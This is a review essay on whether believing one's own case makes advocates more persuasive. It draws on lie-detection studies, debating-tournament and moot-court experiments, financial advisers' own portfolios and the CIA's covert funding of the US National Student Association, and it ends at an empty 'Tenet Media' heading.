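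People are bad at telling when someone is lying mainly because the signs are faint. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, which suggests that they look for the wrong signs, but Hartwig and Bond found that people's actual judgments depend only weakly on eye contact. They depend much more on whether the speaker seems incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent, and the signs people use match the real signs of lying fairly well. In a later review, Hartwig and Bond found that statistical formulas combining several signs classified nearly 70% of speakers correctly, so there are some signs to find, but ordinary listeners miss most of them.

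Almost all of these experiments compare liars with people telling the truth. A self-deceived spokesperson is sincere but wrong, and may lack the accurate details that help make a true account believable. The nine-point advantage reflects both sincerity and accuracy, so sincerity alone may give a smaller advantage.

### Higher stakes and a chance to ask questions

Bond and DePaulo's data give some support to von Hippel and Trivers's objection that laboratory experiments make lying too easy. In experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges were somewhat better at telling lies from truths when the speakers were motivated (a standardised effect of 0.17). Judges who had already seen the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not.

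Other results favour liars. Lies were slightly harder to spot when speakers had time to prepare, as advocates usually do. Across the whole literature, judges rated 57% of unmotivated speakers' statements as true, but only 53% of motivated speakers' statements. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who fear disbelief look like liars even when they are honest. If so, sincere advocates with a lot at stake may look nervous too.

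Belot and van de Ven (2016), in *How private is private information?*, paid people to lie well and to detect lies. They divided 310 participants in Amsterdam into sellers and buyers. Each seller drew a red or black card. The buyer earned €20 for choosing the product that matched the card's colour, while the seller earned €20 if the buyer chose the red product, whatever the card. Sellers had ten seconds, face to face, to make a recommendation, and in half of the rounds the buyer could then question them for another 90 seconds.

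Nobody told the sellers to lie, but those with a black card recommended red about 89% of the time. Buyers followed a recommendation to choose red 62% of the time when it was honest and 50% when it was a lie. In the used-car example, the honest sellers' 12-point advantage would be worth €120, just enough to cover the cost of a false belief. An advantage a few points smaller would not cover it.

Questioning the sellers made no clear difference. The honest sellers' advantage was 10 points without questions and 9 with them when the product was just a card, and 14 points either way when it was a holiday that the seller had to describe. Buyers who knew the seller were more likely to believe an honest recommendation but no better at catching a lie, although this result came mostly from one version of the experiment.

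Some sellers were consistently better at persuading. Those who sold more red products in the first ten rounds tended to sell more in the second ten (a correlation of 0.24), whereas buyers' accuracy in one half did not predict their accuracy in the other. Among sellers who were lying, those who felt more confident that the buyer would follow their advice were more successful. They knew the colour of their card, so their confidence did not come from believing their claim. The correlation was only 0.13, though, and they may have become confident because the buyer looked convinced.

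A prize of €20 is still small, and sellers who were caught lying faced no penalty beyond losing the sale. Belot and colleagues had earlier studied a television game show in which contestants played for high stakes and could promise to cooperate. Viewers could not tell sincere promises from false ones when contestants volunteered them. They did somewhat better when the host had asked the contestant directly, which suggests that questions can sometimes help. Higher stakes and closer contact may raise detection above the usual 54%, but the experiments give little reason to expect a large increase.

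### Written arguments for and against one's own beliefs

A liar who is writing does not need to control their face or voice and can revise anything that sounds wrong. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected 484 pairs of arguments in German and 402 in English to see whether any signs of lying remain. Participants picked a statement they strongly believed, such as "camels store fat in their humps", and explained why they believed it. They then wrote one text arguing for it and another arguing for the opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants the texts would appear in a public forum.

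The researchers checked the texts for features that earlier studies had linked to lying, including fewer uses of "I", vaguer wording and shorter sentences. None was significantly related to whether the writer believed the argument. Software did little better. The best results from large language models were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.50. With one set of instructions, a model scored 0.73 on the team's earlier German texts, but largely because it labelled everything deceptive.

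Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that persuasive writing hides the signs of lying because sincere and insincere writers use the same techniques. The topics may also have mattered. Similar software scored close to 0.80 on an older collection of texts about subjects such as abortion and euthanasia. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of that collection. But people may also find it harder to argue against a moral conviction than against a fact about camels, so the results for camels may not apply to causes that advocates care about deeply.

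These tests used software as the judge, and even a perfect detector would not show which texts persuade people. An insincere argument could be impossible to detect and still be less persuasive. *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) describes an earlier German collection in which writers rated the persuasiveness of their sincere arguments at 3.34 on average and that of their insincere ones at 2.91. They also knew more about the topics on which they were sincere, which could explain the difference on its own. And they reported their beliefs only after writing, so some may have counted as sincere because their own argument had convinced them. Writers' expectations are also a poor guide to what readers think, as Gneezy and Serra-Garcia found with true and false video messages.

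In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people argue for their own side or the opposite side of a political issue, either in a written statement or in an anonymous online debate. Human judges then chose who had the better argument and who was pretending. Participants won only if the judges preferred their argument and thought they meant it, so those arguing against their own view had good reason to sound sincere.

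Gamba and colleagues wanted to reduce hostility between opponents, and they mainly analyzed how the writers and debaters changed. People who argued for the opposite side moved toward it, and part of the shift remained about two weeks later. Those whom the judges found convincing did not change their views more than the others. This result cannot show whether people who persuaded themselves were more convincing, because it combines two groups. For people arguing the opposite side, a positive change meant coming to believe their own argument, but for people arguing their own side, it meant starting to doubt it.

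The most direct comparison of persuasiveness used language models instead of people. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas, with another model as judge. They counted a model as believing an answer if it gave the same one both when they repeated the question and when they reworded it. All four debating models won more often when they argued for the answer they had given beforehand. But when a different model compared single arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, it rated those against the debater's own answer as clearer and more relevant.

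One likely reason for the conflict is that the judge also favored certain answers. In debates where both sides argued at the same time, it chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was debating. If the judge tended to share the debaters' views, debaters would win more often when arguing for the side they believed, even if their arguments were no better. The experiment also cannot show how human audiences respond to human advocates.

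### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

In an experiment published by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001, one member of a group argued against the majority. In some groups, this person appeared to mean what they said. In others, they openly played devil's advocate, arguing the opposing side so that the group would consider it. Groups whose dissenter seemed sincere came up with more and better ideas.

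The groups with a devil's advocate knew that someone had assigned the role. The researchers tried three versions, in which the group did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it was the opposite of the one argued, or knew that it was the same. The sincere dissenter did better than the advocate in all three. The advocate in the third version believed the argument, so disbelief cannot explain the difference there. People seem to take an argument less seriously when they know that the speaker was asked to make it.

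A companion experiment that year found that a devil's advocate could even backfire by prompting people to think of more arguments for their original view. Both experiments measured the thoughts people had, not whether they changed their minds. They also provide little evidence about a knowing liar, who would hide that the position was assigned. Such a liar might stimulate as much thought as a real dissenter until the audience found out.

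### Confidence that owes nothing to belief

An advocate can also gain by seeming sure. Cameron Anderson and colleagues found in 2012 that people who overrated their own ability gained more status in groups, because others thought them more competent. People who overrated themselves spoke more, in a more confident tone, and seemed calmer. The researchers relied on self-ratings, so they could not fully separate people who believed in their ability from those who habitually boasted.

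Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) showed people forecasts from two imaginary financial advisers who predicted whether shares would rise. One adviser gave more extreme probabilities than the other, and more extreme ones than the results justified. People thought this adviser was more knowledgeable and tended to prefer them. Since the advisers were imaginary and had no beliefs, the probabilities alone must have made this impression, and an insincere adviser could state the same ones.

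This and the finding that people associate lying with seeming incompetent suggest that a confident liar looks both more able and more honest. Belief may still help people who cannot act confident without it, which could explain why it seemed to help the unpractised applicants in Munich.

Confident speakers can lose credibility when audiences learn that their confidence was misplaced. In a 2007 experiment by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, people who read witness testimony at first found a witness who was sure of everything more credible than one who admitted doubt about a detail. After learning that the detail was wrong, they found the witness who had admitted doubt more credible.

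Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found the same penalty for advisers who were confident and wrong, as long as people could easily see how accurate the advisers had been. When this information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the records of advisers who sounded surer, so they were less likely to find out when that confidence was misplaced.

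Groups sometimes don't visibly penalise overconfidence even after it is exposed. In three studies published in 2013, Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Moore revealed people's true abilities to their groups, and the groups still thought well of those who had been overconfident. Tenney and colleagues offered a partial explanation in 2019. Speakers who had expressed confidence in words lost standing when they turned out to perform poorly, whereas those who had shown it through their bearing kept more of their advantage. A relaxed posture, unlike a statement such as "I am certain this will work", contains no definite claim that can be proved wrong. This would favour advocates who seem sure without making precise predictions, whether or not they believe their case.

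### Overconfident students and overconfident observers

The title of Shakti Lamba and Vivek Nityananda's 2014 study, *Self-deceived individuals are better at deceiving others*, states Trivers's conclusion. They asked about 70 university students to predict their own marks and those of the others in their tutorial groups, after the first day of the course and again six weeks later. Classmates overestimated the students who overestimated themselves and underestimated those who underestimated themselves. The pattern held after six weeks, when the students knew each other better.

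This is only a correlation. A student's confidence may have misled classmates, but the student may equally have become confident because classmates were impressed. Both may also have relied on the same misleading clue, such as a good school record.

Comparing a student's own prediction and their classmates' predictions with the same mark creates another problem. Suppose they all expect the student to get 65, but the student is ill for the test and gets 55. The student then appears overconfident, and the classmates appear to have overrated the student, both by ten points, although nobody deceived anyone. Bad luck of this kind would produce some correlation between overconfidence and being overrated even if confidence had no effect on other people.

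Experiments give better evidence that one person's confidence can affect another's beliefs. *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies of how people judge their rank among others. When the researchers randomly assigned people to work in pairs, partners became more alike in how far they overrated themselves. Observing an overconfident person also made people more overconfident. The effect carried over to other tasks, lasted for days and could pass through one person to a third. People did not report being aware of it.

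People often respond to a dominant person by becoming more submissive, so an overconfident person could have made others less confident. A 1993 experiment had already suggested that overconfidence spreads, but its participants could see an overconfident person's answers and often copied them, so they may just have trusted those answers more. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people how they ranked against others.

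In these studies, people became more overconfident about their own ability after observing an overconfident member of their own group, but not after observing an outsider. Nobody was trying to convince the observers of a claim, so the results do not show that overconfident advocates persuade people. They also do not show that confidence has to be sincere to spread, since observers could respond only to the confidence they saw.

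## Field evidence from debating tournaments and moot courts

Competitive debaters regularly argue for positions assigned by draw, in front of judges who have debated for years. Law students similarly argue mock appeals in moot courts. Unlike the applicants in Munich, who had one fixed sentence to say, these advocates have to build a case and defend it against opponents.

Schwardmann and colleagues ran field experiments at four international debating tournaments. The first two were in Munich and Rotterdam in spring 2019. The other two, hosted by debating societies in Amsterdam and London, moved online because of the pandemic. In total, 473 debaters from 58 countries argued 19 motions. They were about 21 years old on average and had been debating for more than two years.

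### How the tournaments worked

In the British Parliamentary format, two teams of two people argue for a motion (the proposition) and two teams argue against it (the opposition). The organisers assign sides at random and announce the motion 15 minutes before the debate, and debaters may not look anything up. The researchers surveyed everyone at the start of the tournament, between preparation and the first speech, and again after each debate, before the adjudicators announced the result.

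The researchers measured belief in three ways. First, debaters estimated the chance that a factual statement was true, where its truth would help one side. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for instance, the statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Second, debaters estimated the chance that the proposition would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which the researchers called confidence. This measure excluded the debater's own room so that people's opinion of their own skill would not affect their answer. Debaters could win money for accuracy on both estimates. Third, they chose how to divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause suited one side.

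A common problem in laboratory studies is that participants may suspect the researcher gave them a position because it is correct. Tournaments avoid this problem because they routinely assign sides at random, so debaters know that being assigned a side doesn't make it right. About 19% of the debaters who guessed at the purpose of the research came close to the main hypothesis, but excluding them hardly changed the results.

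### Beliefs before and after the debate

At the start of the tournament, the debaters who would later argue for the proposition and those who would argue for the opposition had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups' average beliefs were 7.2 percentage points apart. The table shows how much more the proposition debaters favoured the motion than the opposition debaters did.

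| Measure | Gap before the debate (95% interval) | Gap after the debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs, percentage points | 7.2 (5.1 to 9.2) | 5.1 (2.6 to 7.5) |
| Confidence, percentage points | 5.9 (4.0 to 7.8) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.5), online only |
| Charity, steps on a nine-step scale | 0.10 (−0.09 to 0.29) | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.39) |

Debaters on both sides seem to have shifted their beliefs toward the positions they argued. At the online tournaments, the adjudicators, who had no side to argue, answered the same factual questions. Their average was 54.6, between the opposition's 51.5 and the proposition's 60.5.

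The charity results are harder to interpret. In Munich and Rotterdam, debaters favoured the charity that suited their side by about a quarter of a step, but the online debaters did not. The charity question was the last and most complicated in a five-minute survey, and Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that debaters at home rushed it. This is plausible because the gap appeared after the debate, when people were less rushed. But donations also depend on people's values, and 15 minutes of preparation may change values less than it changes estimates of facts.

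Being randomly assigned a side affected debaters' factual beliefs at least as much as their own politics did. Debaters who had to argue for the proposition were 7.2 points more inclined to believe facts that helped it, compared with 4.6 points for debaters whose political leaning matched the proposition's. The political gap was only 2.4 points when other debaters classified the motions as left-wing or right-wing. Politics mattered more for the charities. Most of these debaters leaned left, so politics would probably divide the general public more.

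An hour of listening to the other side did not clearly reduce the debaters' bias, though they did take in its arguments. Online, the average number of good arguments they could think of for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap in factual beliefs fell by about 2 points, with a margin of error of 4 points either way, and the gap in confidence grew by about 1 point, which could also be due to chance. The data can't rule out that debating removes most of the factual bias, but a clear gap remained afterwards.

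The political gap in factual beliefs, by contrast, shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues point out that many debaters had just spent an hour arguing against their own politics, while nobody had argued against their assigned side. Hearing good arguments from opponents may therefore do little to change the beliefs of people who are busy answering them.

The bias also outlasted the debate. On the second day of the online tournaments, debaters answered the same factual questions as at the start, and the two sides were still 4.1 points apart. Anyone who wanted to look consistent would have repeated their original answer, which would have narrowed the gap. Schwardmann and colleagues describe the remaining gap as 80% of the effect measured straight after the debates, but that effect includes the two earlier tournaments. The online debaters' own gap had been about 6 points, so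 roughly two-thirds of it remained. By the second day, most of them had argued at least one other motion and had no further use for the belief.

### Experience, larger prizes and the adjudicators' forecasts

Debaters with less than the median amount of experience showed a gap of 10 points in factual beliefs, and more experienced debaters a gap of 4. The pattern was nearly the same for debaters with many and few past successes. The gap in confidence was about 6 points for both less and more experienced debaters. Perhaps experienced debaters know more facts, or have learned to be wary of them, but are no better at judging which side has the stronger case. Experience was not randomly assigned, though, and people who are less prone to self-persuasion may also be more likely to keep debating.

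Online, the researchers varied the prize for an accurate answer between €5 and €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that self-persuasion is robust to a tenfold increase in incentives.

The larger prize was less of a deterrent than it sounds, because the quadratic rule penalises small errors lightly. A debater who shifts an answer by 4 percentage points, about half the gap between the sides, lowers their chance of winning the €50 by only 0.16 percentage points. That costs them eight cents on average, and only if the researchers draw that answer for payment. Even if a fifth of the debaters did all the shifting, by 20 points each, the average cost across all debaters would be 40 cents.

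Schwardmann and colleagues put the cost much higher, at €2. They based this on comparing the debaters with the adjudicators, whose answers gave them about a 4 percentage point higher chance of winning. But the adjudicators may also have known more about the topics, and most of the difference probably did not come from taking sides. So the experiment shows that people do not correct a bias that costs them a few cents, but not whether they would correct one that costs them a lot.

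The researchers also paid adjudicators to predict the answers of each side. The adjudicators expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, compared with an actual gap of 7.8 online, and were almost exactly right about confidence (7.7 points predicted, 7.2 actual). The debating community evidently has the bias despite knowing about it. The adjudicators also tended to predict larger gaps for the motions that produced them, with correlations of 0.36 for factual beliefs and 0.43 for confidence, but with only ten motions, correlations of that size easily arise by chance. Adjudicators may also have inferred that the researchers expected a difference, because they were asked about each side separately.

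The effect varied widely by topic. When debaters argued about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was 0.83 standard deviations, more than three times the average. On a motion to seize empty homes during housing shortages, it was −0.28, meaning that each side was slightly more inclined to believe the facts that helped its opponents. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the variation between motions is real and the rest is due to chance. Motions with larger gaps in factual beliefs did not tend to have larger gaps in confidence. An experiment that tested one topic with one question could therefore have found a large effect or a slightly reversed one.

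### How much comes from one-sided preparation

If self-persuasion is a by-product of searching for arguments, debaters who find more arguments for their own side should shift further toward it. Before each debate, the debaters reported how many good arguments they had found for and against the motion. On average, they had found almost one more for their own side.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the bias this imbalance explains. They multiplied the effect of the assigned side on the share of arguments favouring the proposition by the effect of that share on belief among people on the same side. Online, about 57% of the arguments debaters had thought of supported their own side, so being in the proposition raised the share in its favour by about 14 percentage points. This difference accounted for an estimated 3.2 points of the 6.9-point online confidence gap,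 which implies that a ten-point rise in the share increases confidence by a little over two points.

Across all four tournaments, the imbalance accounted for 44% of the gap in confidence and 14% of the gap in factual beliefs, though the true share for factual beliefs could be zero. The estimate for the charities was 58%, but it means little because there was no clear overall effect for the imbalance to explain.

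The difference between facts and confidence makes sense. A debater who has thought of four arguments for the motion and three against has some reason, however poor, to think that the proposition will win in other rooms. The same arguments are little evidence of what share of Britons gave a certain answer in a survey. Something else must have changed the factual beliefs. It could be the wish to believe, which von Hippel and Trivers describe, or a general impression that one's own side is right, which influences guesses about anything related to it.

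These percentages depend on the strong assumption that nothing else influences both the arguments people find and what they believe. Someone who already leans toward a motion will probably find it easier to think of arguments for it, which would make preparation look more important than it is. Counting arguments is also a crude measure, since one decisive point may outweigh three weak ones, and this would make preparation look less important than it is. Schwardmann and colleagues offer as reassurance that, among debaters on the same side, the share of arguments hardly correlated with factual beliefs (0.06). But the correlation should have been larger if arguments had a strong effect on factual beliefs, so the result mainly confirms that they had no such effect.

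The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish the by-product account from Trivers's. People who fail to allow for their own one-sided preparation may be making an honest mistake, or they may prefer not to notice.

### Comparison with the laboratory

The standardised gap before the debate was 0.26 for factual beliefs, 0.23 for confidence and 0.05 for the charities. The average is 0.18, or 21% of the 0.87 average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues collected. They note that Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found a similar drop for "nudges", small changes in how governments present choices. When government units tried nudges at scale, the effects were about a quarter of those in academic studies.

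The 21% figure probably exaggerates the contrast. As explained earlier, some laboratory effects are too large because of how researchers standardised them, and others shrank on replication. Using the lower values reduces the laboratory average to about 0.5, which makes the field average about a third of it. The charity choice also lowers the field average, and most laboratory studies had no comparable measure. Without the charity choice, the field effect is nearly half the corrected laboratory average.

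The comparison with studies of people's own ability needs a correction in the other direction, because the debating figures of 0.26 and 0.23 combine two opposite shifts, while the ability studies measure one. If the two sides moved equally, each debater shifted by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. That is about the same as the 0.11 for Soldà and colleagues' essay writers and less than half of the 0.31 for the Munich applicants, although the debaters had a whole case to prepare and far more experience of persuading people.

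### Whether belief helped debaters win

After each debate, the adjudicators scored every speaker out of 100, and the scores determined which team won. Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether debaters scored higher when their beliefs matched their side. They used the factual beliefs that debaters had reported at the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions. Because the organisers then drew the sides at random, debaters argued for something they already believed only by chance. The researchers compared each debater's scores across rounds, so differences in talent between debaters could not affect the result.

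A match one standard deviation closer was associated with a score 0.028 higher (95% interval about −0.005 to 0.06). The results for beliefs and confidence measured just before the debate were almost the same (0.032 and 0.028). All three p-values are just under 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and Schwardmann and colleagues call the evidence "only indicative".

The article does not state whether 0.028 is in points or standard deviations of the speaker score. In a 2019 working paper on the first two tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues ran a similar analysis of the same score and found an effect of 0.129 with a standard error of 0.110, apparently in points. The later article has two and a half times as many observations, which should reduce the standard error to about 0.07. The reported standard error is 0.017, about a quarter of that, which suggests that the researchers divided the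 scores by a standard deviation of around four points. In that case, a match one standard deviation better added about a tenth of a point, enough to move an average speaker from the 50th percentile to the 51st. If the unit is points, the effect is even smaller.

Self-persuasion would contribute only a small part of even this. If preparing a side shifts each debater's factual beliefs by 0.13 standard deviations, and a shift of one full standard deviation raises the speaker score by 0.03 standard deviations, the gain is about 0.004 standard deviations, or less than 0.02 points.

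The true benefit could be larger, because an answer about one survey or study is a poor measure of how much someone believes in a whole case. If such answers correlate at only 0.3 with a debater's overall belief, the benefit of believing would be about three times as large, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations. This would still be modest, and sincerity might not account for all of it. People who already believe something have usually heard more arguments for it, so debaters assigned a side they agree with may speak better because they have more to say.

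A more direct test of persuasiveness found no effect of belief. In Munich and Rotterdam, each adjudicator also rated from 1 to 10 how well a debater would convince a general audience, considering body language and other aspects of delivery as well as arguments. If belief removes the signs of insincerity, it should help most with this rating. Before the tournaments, the researchers preregistered a prediction that debaters whose existing beliefs matched their side would get higher ratings, but those debaters did not. When belief was measured on a continuous scale, a match one standard deviation closer lowered the rating by 0.009 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

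The adjudicators hardly agreed in these ratings (0.083, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this may explain the null result. But noise in the ratings makes an estimate less precise without pushing it toward zero, and this estimate is fairly precise. The crude measure of belief is a more serious problem. The ratings also interfered with the adjudicators' deliberations, so the researchers dropped them from the online tournaments, and the later article's evidence that belief helps comes only from the official score.

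The working paper also reports that debates were livelier when more speakers believed their side, with debaters trying to interrupt each other more often (a correlation of 0.18, p = 0.05). Schwardmann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that believers speak more forcefully, but the attempts to interrupt came from the speaker's opponents. Research assistants in the rooms also rated how heated each speech was, and those ratings had almost no relation to belief.

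### Moot court students who believed too much

Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, studied moot court competitions at four American law schools over two years. Students argued for either the petitioner, who brings the appeal, or the respondent. Afterwards, they overwhelmingly said that the side they had represented had the better legal case. According to Spamann, the assignment of sides appears to have been random at three of the four schools.

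These students were far more invested than the debaters. By the time they completed the survey at the end of the competition, they had spent a median of more than 30 hours on the case over several weeks. The long preparation may not have convinced them, since Spamann's own students became biased within 40 minutes. *Attorneys Beware* (Baratz, 2013), a law student's summary of the research, adds that students who had spent more time on the case were not more biased.

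Eigen and Listokin then compared the students' opinions with how their legal writing instructors judged their performance. The more overconfident students did worse. Baratz reports that students with the highest opinion of their case did significantly worse than those who thought the case was close.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if belief made advocates more convincing. But the result is a correlation across students. Eigen and Listokin could use the draw that assigned sides to show that arguing a side changes opinions, but the draw did not determine which students became overconfident. The survey also came after the work, so overconfidence may have resulted from how students prepared rather than affected how well they argued.

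### Why the two results differ

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the benefit in the debating data is close to zero. The main open question is why overconfidence was associated with worse results in moot courts but not at tournaments.

Differences in the audience explain little of this. The judges in both settings were experts trained to look past delivery to the quality of the argument. The law students' instructors probably relied largely on written briefs, where readers cannot see a sincere manner. This could explain why belief did not help the students, but not why it would harm them.

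Neglecting the other side's arguments could weaken a written brief, because the writer has to anticipate objections and a student who thinks the case is easy may miss the strongest ones. This fits Mercier's warning that a one-sided search leaves a speaker without answers to obvious questions. Overconfidence should harm debaters less, because they hear most objections from their opponents during the debate and can answer them on the spot, often with help from a teammate who speaks later.

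In Munich and Rotterdam, debaters who had thought of relatively more arguments for the other side before the debate did not score noticeably higher (a correlation of 0.04 among 196 debaters). Anticipating objections seems to have mattered little in these live debates. It may still matter a great deal in a brief, but nobody appears to have measured how many counterarguments the moot court students had considered.

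A simpler explanation is that weaker students were more overconfident. Suppose that strong students earn 85 marks and weak students 75 when both are 60% sure of their case, and that each extra ten percentage points of confidence adds one mark. If the strong students are 60% sure and the weak students are 80% sure, the weak students earn 77, eight marks less than the strong ones, even though confidence helps everyone. Schwardmann and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each debater with themselves in other rounds.

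This is the most likely explanation, because a student who understands a case poorly will tend to misjudge its merits and write about it badly. The finding that experienced debaters shift less in their factual beliefs is also consistent with this explanation. But when Schwardmann and colleagues compared all the debaters in Munich and Rotterdam without adjusting for talent, those who believed more in their side did not score worse. The correlations with the official score were 0.03 for factual beliefs and 0.02 for confidence. If ability explains the moot court result, overconfidence must be more closely tied to weak ability among law students than it was among these debaters.

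## Records of sales professions and covert influence campaigns

Debaters and law students argue an assigned side for only hours or weeks, and they lose little if they were wrong about it. People who sell for a living may argue for the same products for years, and they also have their own savings to invest. Their personal purchases are better evidence of what they believe than survey answers, because an insincere purchase can cost them thousands.

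### Advisers who buy what they sell

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examined the records of more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and almost 500,000 clients, and found that the advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised their clients to. They traded frequently, chased funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive funds whose managers pick the investments, and diversified too little. Their net returns were −3% a year, similar to those of their clients. This is evidence against the common suspicion that advisers recommend expensive funds for the commission and privately know better, since advisers who knew better should keep their own money somewhere cheaper.

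Advisers who left the industry went on holding expensive portfolios when they had no more clients to impress. This is the best evidence in the study that they were sincere, and did not hold the same funds as their clients only to use "I own it myself" as a sales line. Some may just not have bothered to move their money, though that seems an odd explanation for people who traded so often.

In their 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues added that differences in advisers' beliefs cause substantial variation in the quality and cost of the advice clients get. A ban on commissions would not remove that variation, a conclusion Chen and Gesche also reached from their experiment with risky lotteries. Linnainmaa and colleagues did not examine whether advisers who believe in their funds sell more of them.

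### Mortgage staff who bought houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later assumed that insiders had known that house prices were about to fall. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by comparing the home purchases and sales of 400 midlevel managers in the business with those of 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers, who had no special knowledge of housing.

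Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold property before it, or at least avoided buying more in 2004–2006. The average manager did neither, and some groups increased their exposure to housing particularly aggressively. Cheng, Raina and Xiong conclude that beliefs, not only bad incentives, contributed to the crisis.

The managers' home purchases are weaker evidence of sincerity than the advisers' portfolios. People buy homes to live in, and someone with a large bonus may buy a bigger one whatever they expect prices to do. The managers also dealt in claims on other people's loans, and a manager could have known that the loans in a particular security were bad while thinking that their own neighbourhood was safe. Some managers were on the buying side of the market and had nobody to persuade. The purchases count against the idea that these people secretly foresaw a general collapse,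 but they don't show that everyone believed every pitch.

### Why the records cannot show self-persuasion

People who believe in a product are more likely to take a job selling it. If 30% of people think skilled managers can beat the market, and those people are four times as likely as everyone else to become financial advisers, about 63% of new advisers will hold this view before they meet a client. The share may rise further as employers hire enthusiasts and sceptics quit.

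Firms also train their staff. An adviser whose employer taught them that expensive funds are worth the money, and who had no particular reason to doubt it, is misinformed rather than self-deceived. The advisers' behaviour after leaving the industry does not show which explanation is right, because they would keep their expensive funds whether they had always believed in them, been taught to by their firm, or talked themselves into it over years of selling.

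Portfolio records from before people became advisers would help show whether their beliefs changed on the job, and so would commissions that firms assigned at random. The laboratory experiments did assign commissions at random, and they showed that commissions can change what advisers choose for themselves. Some of the pattern in Canada may therefore come from self-persuasion, but nobody can tell from these records how much.

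Anyone who wants sincere advocates can use the same sorting by finding people who already agree and paying them to continue. The organisers of two well-documented covert campaigns did this and hid the source of the money.

### The CIA and the National Student Association

In the 1950s and 1960s, the CIA secretly subsidised the US National Student Association, a federation of student governments. The association competed with the Communist-controlled International Union of Students for influence over students abroad. Michael Warner, deputy chief of the CIA's History Staff, wrote a secret account of this and two similar programmes. The US National Archives has since published a version with many passages censored.

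The CIA called people "witting" once it had let them in on the secret. The political scientist Karen Paget, who later wrote *Patriotic Betrayal*, a history of the affair, became witting in October 1965 because of her marriage to a former student president. According to her alma mater, the University of Colorado Boulder (2015), her hosts took her to a safe house in Washington at night and manipulated her into signing a security oath before they told her anything. Breaking the oath carried a 20-year prison term.

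Very few of the association's officials knew about the money, according to the State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts*, sent in 1967 after the story broke. The association's top leaders knew, but most of the students who debated and voted at its annual congresses did not.

The telegram also justified the secrecy by arguing that covert money let American students speak for themselves, whereas everyone knew that delegates from totalitarian countries had to repeat their government's line. The diplomats were defending an embarrassing programme, so their account is not neutral. But Warner describes a similar need for credibility. Students from newly independent countries watched how the association dealt with racism at home, and in 1956 twenty of its former officers signed a public letter to foreign students about the problem. The same letter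 from a known branch of the US government would probably have carried less weight.

The drawback was that the CIA could not tell members what to think. According to a Hudson Institute review of Paget's book, by the early 1960s conservatives and liberals who were unaware of the CIA's role were fighting each other inside the association. Conservatives persuaded several colleges to withdraw, and members then moved left. The annual congress criticised the escalation of the war in Vietnam in 1965. In 1966, while the CIA was still funding the association, the congress called for an immediate halt to the bombing and the withdrawal of American troops.

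Accounts differ on how much control the CIA kept. Its director, Richard Helms, told a congressional committee that it had handed over money and made no effort to guide the organisation. This seems inconsistent with Warner's history, in which the CIA rarely intervened in political debates but did so when officers feared a split or a takeover by extremists. The New Left activists Todd Gitlin and Bob Ross argued in 1967 that the open debate was itself useful to the CIA. In their view, small victories kept radicals busy and made the association look legitimate, while the leadership kept control.

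Hiding the arrangement from staff also caused practical problems. Michael Wood, the association's director of development, could not understand why its fundraising was so secretive and slack, and he threatened to resign unless he got more responsibility. The president, Philip Sherburne, knew about the arrangement and had come to doubt that it was right. In March 1966, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Spying on Students*, he broke his oath of secrecy and told Wood the truth over a meal. Wood took the story to the magazine *Ramparts*, whose reporters traced the money through a series of foundations.

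*Ramparts* announced its findings in February 1967, and Time's *The Silent Service* called the article "essentially accurate". According to the epilogue to Warner's history, also in the National Archives, reporters then took less than a week to expose dozens of other organisations that the CIA had secretly supported. A presidential panel recommended that no federal agency give covert money to American educational or voluntary organisations. Warner counts the affair among the worst operational breakdowns in the CIA's history.

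Exposure also turned some of the association's own people against the programme. Its public relations director in the 1950s later complained, "The few who knew prostituted us all." However, not knowing about the CIA funding may have protected people's reputations. Warner found that no prominent figure in another CIA-funded group, the Congress for Cultural Freedom, suffered much harm. He was writing for the CIA, but the people he names, such as Raymond Aron and Arthur Schlesinger, did remain respected.

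### Tenet Media

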